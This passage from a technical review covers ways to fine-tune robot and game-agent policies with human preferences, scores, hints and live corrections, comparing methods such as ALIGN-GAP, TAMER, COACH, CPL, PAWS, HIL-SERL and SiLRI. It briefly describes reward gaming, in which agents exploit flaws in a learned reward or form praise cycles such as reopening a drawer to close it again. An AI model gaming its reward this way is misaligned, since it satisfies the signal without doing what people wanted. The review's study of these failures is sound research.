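In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target while staying out of a forbidden area. After fine-tuning, it took a completely different route that avoided the area, but success fell from 98% to 90% and the average attempt took 120 steps instead of 58. In block stacking, fine-tuning on a preference for centring one block on the other reduced the average final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 cm and raised success from 88% to 92%. A preference for lining up the blocks' edges raised success to 96%. These preferences helped with the task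 presumably because neater stacks are more stable, whereas avoiding the forbidden area required a detour.

The strength of the penalty mattered most in the pushing task. The robot followed the reward model and became much worse at the task when the penalty was too weak, and its behaviour barely changed when the penalty was too strong.

Two other experiments show that the penalty can fail. Ding and colleagues tried the learned reward with a KL penalty and no written reward, and the hands became much worse at their tasks while scoring high on human-likeness. Stronger penalties gave similar results, even though a strong enough penalty should keep the policy close to the original. In Lee and colleagues' peg task, a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse at the high learning rate, and success was still zero in all five runs that combined a penalty with the low rate. The penalty may have failed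 at the high rate because it works through the same updates as the reward, so it can't prevent damage from updates that are too large. At the low rate, it may have been too strong for a task that required new behaviour.

### Shifting the objective gradually

Liu and colleagues designed ALIGN-GAP, a method for aligning game agents, to avoid an abrupt change of reward. It needs only ten recorded episodes of the desired style. The system pairs a human clip with one of the agent's and always labels the human clip as better, so nobody has to compare clips. It then trains a transformer reward model R on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The model can therefore learn any difference between the human's play and the agent's, including the human's mistakes.

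The next step, calibration, focuses the reward on what the agent has yet to learn:

R_calibrated = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here τ is a stretch of the agent's current behaviour, and τ′ contains the same situations with the actions the base policy would have taken. If the current actions score 3 and the base policy's would have scored 1, the agent's reward is 2. If both score 3, the reward is 0. At the start of fine-tuning the two policies are identical, so the reward is close to zero.

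Finally, a curriculum moves the agent from the written reward to the calibrated one:

r = (1 − α) × r_written + α × R_calibrated

Over a million steps of fine-tuning, α rises from 0 to 1. The two rewards have equal weight halfway through, and the written reward has no weight at the end. After that, the agent is rewarded for using an old skill only if the recorded style requires it.

Liu and colleagues report better alignment than the baselines on 17 of 21 tasks, but none of the "human" data came from people. For the twelve D4RL tasks, which use simulated walking and running robots, they trained other agents to act as the human players, using the same written reward with different weights for staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. For the nine Atari tasks, they used Google's Atari Replay Dataset, which contains games that learning agents played during training, and sorted the recordings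 into three styles per game.

The figure of 17 also measures similarity in game score, which is narrower than similarity in style. ALIGN-GAP's score came closest to that of the "human" data on nine of the twelve D4RL tasks and eight of the nine Atari tasks. The paper warns that similar scores don't necessarily mean similar style. The Atari targets were also much weaker than the base agents. In Alien, for example, the base agent scored 3,069 and the three target styles scored between 460 and 982, so an agent had to become much worse at the game to count as aligned.

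The D4RL tasks in which the target style also scored well are better tests of whether an agent keeps its skill. One running style put ten times the usual weight on moving forward, and its stand-in scored 105. When Liu and colleagues simply replaced the written reward with the reward model, the fine-tuned agent's score fell to about zero. With ALIGN-GAP, the agent scored within one point of the target.

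They also ranked nine agents on each D4RL task by how closely their scores matched the stand-in's under the reward used to train the stand-in. ALIGN-GAP's average rank was 1.3, compared with 2.9 without calibration and 5.4 without the curriculum, so the curriculum's gradual change of reward seems to provide most of the benefit. Even with six million steps, as many as ALIGN-GAP's initial training and fine-tuning combined, an agent retrained from scratch scored further from the target than ALIGN-GAP on ten of the twelve tasks.

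### Changing only part of the agent

Freezing most of the policy's weights also limits how much it can forget, and training the rest was enough to teach the *Bleeding Edge* agent its preferred jump pad. *HiL-ResRL* instead leaves the base policy unchanged and trains a second network to adjust its actions. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), these adjustments start close to zero, so the agent initially behaves almost exactly as before. The researchers collect 20,000 steps of this behaviour and, in some versions, use them to warm up the value function before the adjustments change.

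Freezing protects the stored skill, but the agent can still perform worse if the adjustments become large. Freezing also limits what the agent can learn. If a frozen network has never learned to detect how loud a drawer is, new output layers can't make the arm respond to the noise.

### Several agents and one preference

When several agents act together, it can be unclear which of them caused a good or bad result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated swarm of five boats that defend an island against five faster attackers. After 100 million steps of training on a written reward, the boats succeeded 85.3% of the time, but they wandered out of their assigned area, crossed each other's paths dangerously, and sometimes left one boat to deal with several attackers.

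Kim and colleagues labelled each boat as good or poor within an episode instead of comparing whole teams, so the reward model didn't have to infer which boats were responsible for a team's result. Each pairing of a good boat with a poor one counts as a comparison, so three good boats and two poor ones give six comparisons, all between boats that faced the same attackers. The labels came from a script written by ChatGPT that applied fixed rules for each preference, so the study doesn't show how consistently people would label the boats.

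Each reward model learned from 10,000 episodes. The table shows how often it predicted the script's labels correctly.

| Preference | Labels for the team | Labels for single boats |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Avoid crossing paths | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| One boat per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% |

Labelling single boats made no difference to the first preference, which is easy to recognise. It helped most with crossing paths, where a few boats may be at fault while the rest of the team behaves well. When the researchers deliberately made 10% of the single-boat labels wrong, accuracy on crossing paths was still 95.0%.

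They then added the single-boat model's reward, weighted by λ, to the written reward. They warmed up the value function for 2 million steps and fine-tuned the boats for 10 million steps, a tenth of the original training.

| Preference | Task success, before and after | Preference met, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | 85.3% → 84.7% | 67.7% → 72.4% |
| Avoid crossing paths | 85.3% → 89.5% | 38.6% → 45.0% |
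| One boat per attacker | 85.3% → 88.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

The boats kept their skill, but their style improved only modestly. Even after fine-tuning, they met the preference about crossing paths less than half the time. The researchers didn't fine-tune any boats with the team-level reward models, so it isn't clear how much the more accurate labels would improve behaviour.

Task success rose for the two preferences whose learned rewards correlated positively with the written reward (0.31 for crossing paths and 0.20 for one boat per attacker). For staying inside the area, the correlation was −0.22 and success fell slightly. This fits Chen and colleagues' results, in which preferences that suited the task also improved performance. However, Kim and colleagues had no comparison group that trained for another 10 million steps on the written reward alone, so some of the improvement may have come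 from the extra training.

The weight λ mattered here too. For both staying inside the area and assigning one boat to each attacker, task success stayed fairly stable up to a weight of 5 but fell to zero at weights of 25 or more. At the largest weights, the boats even became worse at dividing the attackers between them, perhaps because a boat that no longer pursues attackers can't be matched with one.

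## Can human judgements train a policy without a learned reward function?

Several methods let people's judgements change a policy without a learned reward function. This avoids having to choose a weight for the learned reward; Kim and colleagues' boats stopped defending the island when that weight was too high. Some methods use a person's "good" or "bad" to adjust the agent while it acts. Others train the policy on recorded comparisons in a supervised step, much like behavioural cloning. Many of these methods still fit a network to the judgements, so they differ from reward learning mainly in omitting the long phase of reinforcement learning on that network's predictions.

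### Three readings of "good"

Suppose the owner of the drawer-closing arm scores each attempt as it happens, and call the score h. If h is a reward, standard reinforcement learning applies. In Q-learning, for instance, each score changes the estimated value of the action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size and s′ is the next situation. One early system in the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues used scores of +0.5 and −0.5 as rewards and counted silence as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent trainers but did worse when the feedback was inconsistent.

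TAMER treats h as a judgement that already includes the long-run consequences, so it needs no term for the future. It learns an estimate Ĥ of the person's feedback and takes the action with the highest estimate:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α w [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The weight w is the probability that the person meant this particular action, given how long people take to react.

COACH treats h as an advantage. It puts the score where a policy-gradient algorithm would normally put its own estimate of the advantage, and changes the policy's weights θ directly:

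θ ← θ + α h ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive score therefore always raises the action's probability, a negative score lowers it, and the probability does not change when the human gives no score.

These rules produce different results once the arm has learned to push gently. Suppose the owner first gave a moderate shove +2, because it was better than a slam, and later gave a gentle push +4. The arm now pushes gently every time, so the owner either lowers the score to +1 or stops praising it. Each attempt is a single decision, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards the new score.

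| Reading | Praise drops to +1 | Praise stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Push falls from 4 to 2.5, then 1.75, and the arm goes back to shoving | Push falls from 4 to 2, then 1, and the arm goes back to shoving |
| Value (TAMER) | Push falls from 4 to 2.5, then 1.75, and the arm goes back to shoving | No change |
| Advantage (COACH) | Push becomes more likely | No change |

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot. They used TAMER to train a small wheeled TurtleBot, giving it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball and teaching it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward, because one reward was less than the total it had learned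 to predict.

An experiment in the same paper tested whether people score this way. Online workers trained virtual dogs whose behaviour was scripted in advance. On the third attempt, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route, and the workers scored its first step from −50 to 50. The average score was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking that route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one. The score for the same action depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, which fits an advantage rather than a fixed reward.

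Treating feedback as a reward can also create what MacGlashan and colleagues call positive reward cycles. An arm praised each time it closes the drawer might learn to reopen it and close it again. TAMER is less prone to this because it does not plan for future praise. Researchers still disagree about how to classify TAMER. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, put it under reward, but their 2021 survey put it under value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a replacement for the task reward. The update rule matters more than the label, because TAMER fits immediate scores, as a reward model would, and then uses them as values when choosing actions.

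MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH's basic update reaches a local optimum if the trainer's scores equal the true advantages, but to give such scores, real trainers have to guess what the agent usually does. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that with reward, policy or even advantage feedback, COACH can end up with a worse policy than it should. They proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges with all three.

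### The first deep versions

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but one of the researchers did the training and the robot relied on hand-built image features. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours and failed at the two that combined several lessons. Learning from raw images with so little feedback required further changes.

In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues first trained a network on images from random play to compress each game image into 100 numbers. They then froze it, so human feedback only had to train a small network on top. They also stored and reused all the feedback, so roughly four button presses per 100 game steps produced about 14 updates.

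Nine people each trained an agent to play Atari Bowling for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Another nine people made no progress with the original TAMER. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed within 15 minutes, although they normally train for much longer.

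Bowling suits this method well because a roll involves few important decisions and anyone can see how many pins fell. Most trainers waited for the pins to fall before pressing a button, two to four seconds after the throw, so Warnell and colleagues spread each trainer's feedback evenly over the actions of roughly the preceding four seconds. Concentrating the credit on more recent actions did worse.

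In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) made similar changes to COACH. Their Deep COACH also freezes a pretrained image network and stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a score. Actions just before the score get the most credit. When the algorithm reuses an old window, it corrects for how much more or less likely the current policy is to take those actions than the earlier policy was.

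It also adds a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities close together. The ordinary COACH agent sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of criticism could change its behavior. If an agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a few scores are enough to reverse which is more likely, and the trainer sees the effect at once.

In a small Minecraft room, the agent had to walk to a gold block or patrol the walls clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 scores. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many scores before its behaviour began to change. On the patrol it kept stopping, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH had lapses too, but nearly always recovered. It kept walking near the end of the patrol task, when the trainers had almost stopped giving feedback.

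The advantage reading predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. Two of the researchers gave all the feedback, and they slowed the game down to give themselves time to react. There were only five runs of one task and three of the other. Neither deep version started from a policy that could already do the task. MacGlashan and colleagues had suggested starting COACH from demonstrations and fine-tuning it with live feedback, which would be closer to what an owner of a trained robot needs.

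### Fifty trainers, and what happens when they leave

Later work used many more trainers and went back to treating feedback as a reward. In the system of Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a person moves a mouse over a window to give a continuous score between −1 and 1 while the agent acts. The system adds this score to the environment's own reward, which is usually sparse:

r = r_human + r_environment

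Fifty adults with no training in the algorithm each guided agents in a bowling game, a maze with hidden treasure and a game of hide-and-seek. With ten minutes of human feedback, success rates were up to 30% higher than with the same kind of reinforcement learning without it. This is much better evidence about ordinary users than results from two researchers in a Minecraft room. However, the agents also learned from a written reward.

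While a person gives scores, GUIDE trains a network to imitate those scores, and the network provides them after the person leaves. GUIDE therefore still needs a learned reward function, because an agent that learns only from live feedback stops improving when the feedback stops.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the recorded scores and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that trainers reward exploring early on and later expect results. To correct for this, they compare scores only within windows of ten consecutive moments, about five seconds, which gives 45 pairs per window. This works better if standards drift slowly than if the trainer is inattentive, which could produce a similar pattern. Scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as ties. They then train a reward model on these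 pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The agents trained for another 15 to 50 minutes without a person. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, these reward models produced better agents than GUIDE's imitation of the raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure maze. Ji and Chen then let all 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trained on the votes. This gave the best results in every game, and in the maze and hide-and-seek it beat a detailed reward written by experts. Removing either the short windows or the ties made the agents worse.

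### Hints about which way to change

A low score indicates that an action was bad but not how to improve it. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) ask the trainer for a direction instead, such as "more to the left". This is easier to give than a correct action, since the trainer doesn't need to know exactly how far left to go.

A network φ learns to predict the hint for any situation and action, and then adjusts the base policy's action repeatedly:

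a_(k+1) = a_k + φ(s, a_k)

The adjustments stop when they become very small or after a maximum number of steps. A bound also keeps the final action close to the original one. The base policy's weights never change. Adjusted actions lead to unfamiliar situations, so the researchers collect further hints on the adjusted behaviour and retrain φ.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Rotating the scanner by 15° cut the robot's success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 hints raised it to 82%. Another 500 or so hints trained the robot to pass obstacles on a chosen side. It had previously gone left and right equally often, but afterwards it took the preferred side 96% of the time. Its success rate was 83%, compared with 80% before.

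The method failed when the robot moved to a building with doorways and narrow corridors. Success was 68% without any adjustment, 65% with adjustments of up to 60° and 61% with adjustments of up to 180°. Collisions rose from 4% to 21% with the 180° limit. Large adjustments were necessary, though. A planning program that chose the corrections itself reached 93% success with the 180° limit but only 73% with the 60° limit. Hints could therefore fix a habit or a miscalibrated sensor, but not teach the robot a new way to navigate.

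Programs gave the hints in all of these tests, although they are labelled human feedback in the results tables. In the one experiment with a real person, the researchers gave 500 hints in under 40 minutes, or about five seconds each, to help train a navigation policy from scratch. That policy then steered a real robot through several obstacle courses. The researchers did not test whether people's hints adapt an existing policy as well as the programs' hints did.

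### Turning comparisons into a supervised loss

Hints and scores need someone to judge individual actions. Comparisons of recorded clips can also train a policy directly, with a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023 under the name direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the objective in the previous section, reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For a single decision, the best policy is

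π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where π₀ is the base policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] + β ln Z(s)

Z(s) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible action. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(s) is the same for two actions in the same situation, so it cancels. Writing m for β ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)], the predicted probability of a preference becomes

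P(a₁ over a₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m₁ − m₂)))

and the loss is −ln P for the option the person chose. It contains only the policy being trained and the base policy, so ordinary supervised training can minimise it.

In the drawer arm example, the direct loss gives the same policy as reinforcement learning. The arm's base policy slams 80% of the time. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a gentle push, the best policy pushes gently about 40% of the time. That policy has m = 0.70 for the push and −0.30 for the slam. The difference is 1, which equals the gap in reward, so the policy predicts that the owner prefers the push in 73.1% of comparisons. If the owner did prefer it that often, minimizing the direct loss would produce the same policy without anyone estimating a reward.

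### What changes over many steps

The effect of each word a language model writes is fairly simple, because the word is just added to the existing text, whereas a robot's next situation depends on both its action and its surroundings.

For behaviour over many steps, the quantity m no longer equals the reward. It equals the advantage, with the penalty's future costs included:

β ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

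If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. Adding up the steps then makes all the intermediate values cancel:

Σ m = total reward + V(end) − V(start)

If two complete episodes start from the same state, their starting values are equal and their final values are zero. The difference between their summed advantages is therefore the difference in total reward, so the direct loss still works. For short clips from different points in a task, the value terms don't cancel, so the loss compares advantages instead of rewards.

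Uncertain outcomes cause a more serious problem. Suppose the arm can also flick the drawer. The flick closes it well 80% of the time, worth 1 to the owner, and jams it 20% of the time, worth −6. A steady push is always worth 0. The flick averages −0.4, so the push is better. But an owner who judges each result will prefer the flick in about 59% of comparisons, because its result usually looks better. The direct loss uses only these preferences, so it makes flicks more likely. A reward model that scores the results could learn to give jams a very low score, and reinforcement learning would then average the scores over successes and jams.

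*GRAPE* (2024) applies the direct loss to whole episodes of a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into robot actions. It adds up m over every step of a preferred episode and a rejected one, and trains the policy to widen the gap between the two sums. The cancellation above justifies this as long as both episodes start in the same situation and chance has little effect. The system, rather than people, ranks the robot's attempts by whether they succeeded, how likely they were under the policy, and how well they met conditions that a vision-language model generated for each stage of the task.

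Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles short clips by adopting the regret-based model of preferences, in which people add up advantages. If the best policy also gets a bonus of strength α for varied actions, each action's advantage equals α ln π(a|s). A clip's score is therefore

S = Σ γ^t α ln π(a_t|s_t)

and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the scores of the two clips. This also solves the flick problem, provided the owner judges the decision and not the result. An owner who knows that flicks are risky would have to reject even a lucky one.

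Suppose α = 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If the product for the rejected clip is 0.3, the predicted chance of the recorded answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. Training is meant to raise this figure, but it can do so by making both clips less likely. Products of 0.02 and 0.01 give 67%, although the preferred sequence of actions is now ten times less likely and the policy mostly takes actions that nobody has judged. CPL limits this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula.

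### Copying the better clips more strongly

PAWS, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, takes a middle course. It does train a network on the comparisons, to estimate advantages, but it never uses reinforcement learning to maximise them. Instead, it copies the recorded clips with different weights:

maximise Σ exp(A(τ) / λ) Σ ln π(a_t|s_t)

A(τ) is the total estimated advantage of clip τ, and every action in the clip gets the same weight. Since the policy only copies recorded actions, training does not push it towards behaviour outside the recordings.

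The constant λ sets how selective the copying is. Take two clips with advantages of 2 and 0. With λ = 1 their weights are 7.4 and 1, and with λ = 5 they are 1.5 and 1. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ through the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which measures how many clips effectively contribute. Here it is 1.3 for λ = 1 and 1.9 for λ = 5. They fixed the effective sample size at 10% of the data for robot arms and 30% for walking and running. In their tests, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a less selective setting did better with only 50, since 10% of so few clips is too little to learn from.

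Using one weight for the whole clip improved results, because comparisons don't determine how good each step was. When the researchers kept the advantage network but weighted each action by its own estimate, average success on ten Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to between 63% and 67%. This result depends on the recordings, in which a clip was usually good or bad throughout because a single policy had produced it. The researchers expect per-step weights to do better when a clip mixes good and bad actions.

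### How the two routes compare

Taranovic and colleagues also gave the same recordings and labels to direct methods and to methods that learn a reward or advantage. The table shows average success on the ten Meta-World tasks.

| Method | What it learns from the comparisons | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing (copies recorded actions) | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | The policy | 42.9% | 67.6% |
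| CPL with a KL penalty | The policy | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | Q-values, without a separate reward model | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| P-IQL | Advantages, then reinforcement learning on recordings | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | A reward, then reinforcement learning on recordings | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS (transformer version) | Advantages of clips, then weighted copying | 51.6% | 78.2% |

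With 50 labels, CPL did worse than plain cloning, and no method gained much. With 500, CPL clearly helped but stayed about six points behind Preference Transformer. The ranking varied by task, and CPL scored highest on opening a drawer (79%) and pressing a button (87%).

The simulated labeller ranked clips by how likely an expert policy was to take the recorded actions. This is close to ranking them by advantage, as CPL assumes people do, so the labels should have suited CPL. It still did worse than a reward model, probably because a policy can learn little from a few hundred pairs without a network that generalises the judgements to other clips. PAWS also has such a network, so its lead is not evidence that learning a separate score is unnecessary.

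The small test using labels from ten people gave similar results. CPL opened the door 56% of the time, well below plain cloning, and pressed the button 48% of the time, slightly above cloning. Preference Transformer succeeded 77% of the time on the door and 55% on the button, so it nearly matched PAWS on the button but not on the door.

The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score any amount of new behaviour without more human labels. These tests left out that advantage because no method could collect new behaviour during training. CPL learns only from the labelled pairs, and 50 comparisons of 64-step clips contain at most 6,400 steps. If the arm later has to open a drawer that sticks, a direct method needs new labelled clips of sticking drawers, while a reward model might already give good attempts a high score.

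The same practice lets an agent find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Supervised methods don't search for high scores, and they avoid the instability of a reward that changes during training, but they still have settings to tune, such as α in CPL and the effective sample size in PAWS. For a small change to a robot that can't safely practise, weighted copying looks like the better choice on this evidence, as long as the recordings already contain some of the behaviour people want.

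## How do live corrections train a robot?

A robot that can practise under supervision doesn't have to rely on recorded behaviour. A person watches it, takes over with a hand controller when it is about to fail, gets it back on course and returns control. Most of the systems described here use this method to train a policy from scratch with the help of a few demonstrations, but it can also improve a policy that already has some skill.

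### What the system stores

Suppose the drawer arm reaches for the drawer, drifts left and needs help to line up again. The table shows a very short attempt with two replay buffers, one for human actions and one for everything during practice.

| Step | Robot's choice | What the arm does | Reward | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach forward | Reach forward | 0 | Practice |
| 2 | Drift left | Drift left | 0 | Practice |
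| 3 | Drift left | Move right (person) | 0 | Practice and human |
| 4 | Drift left | Line up (person) | 0 | Practice and human |
| 5 | Push | Push | 1 | Practice |

For each step, the system stores the observation, the action the arm actually took, the reward and the next observation. Some methods also keep the action the robot would have taken.

The correction at step 3 can be useful in three ways. First, it is a demonstration for the robot to copy. HG-DAgger, an imitation method that many later studies use as a baseline, adds corrections to the demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate both. Second, it is experience from which the value function can learn that moving right led to a reward two steps later. The value function could have learned the same thing if the robot had moved right by itself. Third, it is evidence that the person preferred moving right to drifting left, and it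 suggests that the drift at step 2 was already a mistake. *RLIF* uses only this evidence, treating the interventions themselves as the reward signal, so the person doesn't have to be a near-perfect operator.

### Training with HIL-SERL

The best-known system is HIL-SERL, short for human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach robot arms to install computer parts, assemble a shelf and thread a timing belt over pulleys. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Training goes as follows:

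1. An operator steers the robot through the task and marks the images that show success. About 200 images of success and 1,000 others, which take around five minutes to collect, train a success detector that is usually over 95% accurate.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the human buffer.
3. The robot practises, choosing an action ten times a second. The detector gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
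4. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover.
5. Meanwhile, a separate process trains the policy on the stored steps and regularly sends new weights to the robot.

The learning algorithm, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from the human buffer and half from the practice buffer. If the human buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer 30,000, each human step is drawn about 15 times as often as a practice step. RLPD then updates the Q-values much as Q-learning does, but it uses the action the current policy would take next instead of the highest-valued action. It also shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for variety.

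This procedure lets the policy depart from what the operator does. Discounting makes earlier success worth more, so a robot that finds a quicker route while practising will come to take it instead of the operator's.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, training both on the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. The table shows success rates over 100 trials for some of the tasks.

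| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

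Over all 12 tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7% and HIL-SERL never failed, though a method with a perfect score in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Two of the tasks provide little evidence about live corrections, because intervening was impractical while the robot whipped a block out of a Jenga tower or flipped an object in a pan. The imitation baseline for those two used only demonstrations.

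Live corrections helped most on harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. With 20 demonstrations plus live corrections, it succeeded at both every time. Corrections probably help more than extra demonstrations because they cover the situations the robot itself gets into.

Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend that the operator make specific corrections, frequently at the start and less often as the policy improves. They warn against repeatedly taking over for a long time and finishing the task, because this can make the value function overestimate how well the robot is doing.

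### Why corrections are often poor

People find it hard to give good corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people familiar with operating robots remotely as they supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. According to a reference value function for each task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. We'd expect about 50% if people's actions were no better than the robot's. Every participant's corrections were also less efficient than their demonstrations, perhaps because a correction starts from the awkward position the robot has reached.

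The timing of corrections adds to the problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who takes over when the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. A more patient supervisor intervenes later, but a single serious error still triggers an immediate takeover. Real supervisors don't have a fixed threshold, and *GAINS* (2026) points out that reaction delays and differences in judgement lead them to intervene at different times in similar situations. Its method learns the range of returns that may follow an action instead of just the average, and explores cautiously. *ROVE* (2026) also treats corrections to humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

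Poor corrections cause different problems depending on how a method uses them. A policy that copies them learns the operator's hesitation. A value function can learn that a clumsy action made no progress, but when a late correction rescues the episode, the function can also assign high value to the mistakes that came before it. A method that assumes the person's action was better than the robot's will sometimes train the robot to do worse.

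### Deciding how much to copy

One solution is to copy people only where they are consistent. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, examined 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operator's actions were similar when picking up the knot but varied widely where the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI, therefore learns the average human action h(s) for each situation and its standard deviation σ, and trains the policy π with this loss:

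loss = [−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

The weight λ(s) sets how much copying matters in situation s. It rises when the squared distance between the policy's action and the human average exceeds 6σ + 0.1, and otherwise falls towards zero. This threshold is 0.4 when σ is 0.05 and 1.9 when σ is 0.3. A squared distance of 1.9 is large when each part of an action lies between −1 and 1. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1, giving copying more than half the total weight, and later settled at about 0.3, or 23% of the weight.

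The researchers trained two types of robot arm on eight tasks, for 40 to 65 minutes each. They then tested each method on four of the tasks, with 15 trials per task. ConRFT, another baseline, fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with the same kind of corrections.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 53% | 27% | 47% | 67% |
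| Hanging the knot | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 87% |

SiLRI also reached 90% success in at most half of HIL-SERL's training time. The ICML 2026 version of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports a similar speedup across nine tasks. When the researchers moved objects during an attempt, SiLRI's average success rate fell from 88% to 68%, and HG-DAgger's fell from 72% to 22%.

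On the knot task, HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, did well at first, but its success rate during training fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. A test on the T-shaped block with one skilled and one unskilled operator also suggests that copying every correction is risky, though the evidence is weak because there was only one training run per operator. Near the end of training, SiLRI averaged about 74% success and was fairly consistent between the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more.

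Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use each correction as a comparison between two actions in the same situation. Their system stores the person's action a₊ and the action a₋ that the robot was about to take. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it minimises

β(s) × (‖a − a₊‖ − ‖a − a₋‖)

where a is the current policy's action. This pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s) controls how strongly. At a takeover, its target is 1 / (1 + exp(−A)), where A is the estimated value of the person's action minus that of the policy's current action. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero.

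If the two actions look equally good, the target is 0.5. Since success earns a reward of 1, the difference A should mostly stay between −1 and 1, which puts the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore weakens the influence of a poor correction but doesn't remove it. In a bell-pressing task, a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%. A gate whose target was 0.5 at every takeover still reached 100%, but its attempts were slower. Comparing the two actions' values therefore seems to matter less for success than varying the weight between situations.

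With OHP-RL, the robot pressed the bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL's success rates on the same tasks were 98%, 36% and 16%, and SiLRI's were 100%, 46% and 66%. In another sandbag test, the operator moved the robot away from danger but not towards the goal, and success fell to 30% with SiLRI and 52% with OHP-RL. An action that only leads to safety is a bad example to copy, but the robot can still learn from the action that made the takeover necessary.

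### Lowering the value of earlier mistakes

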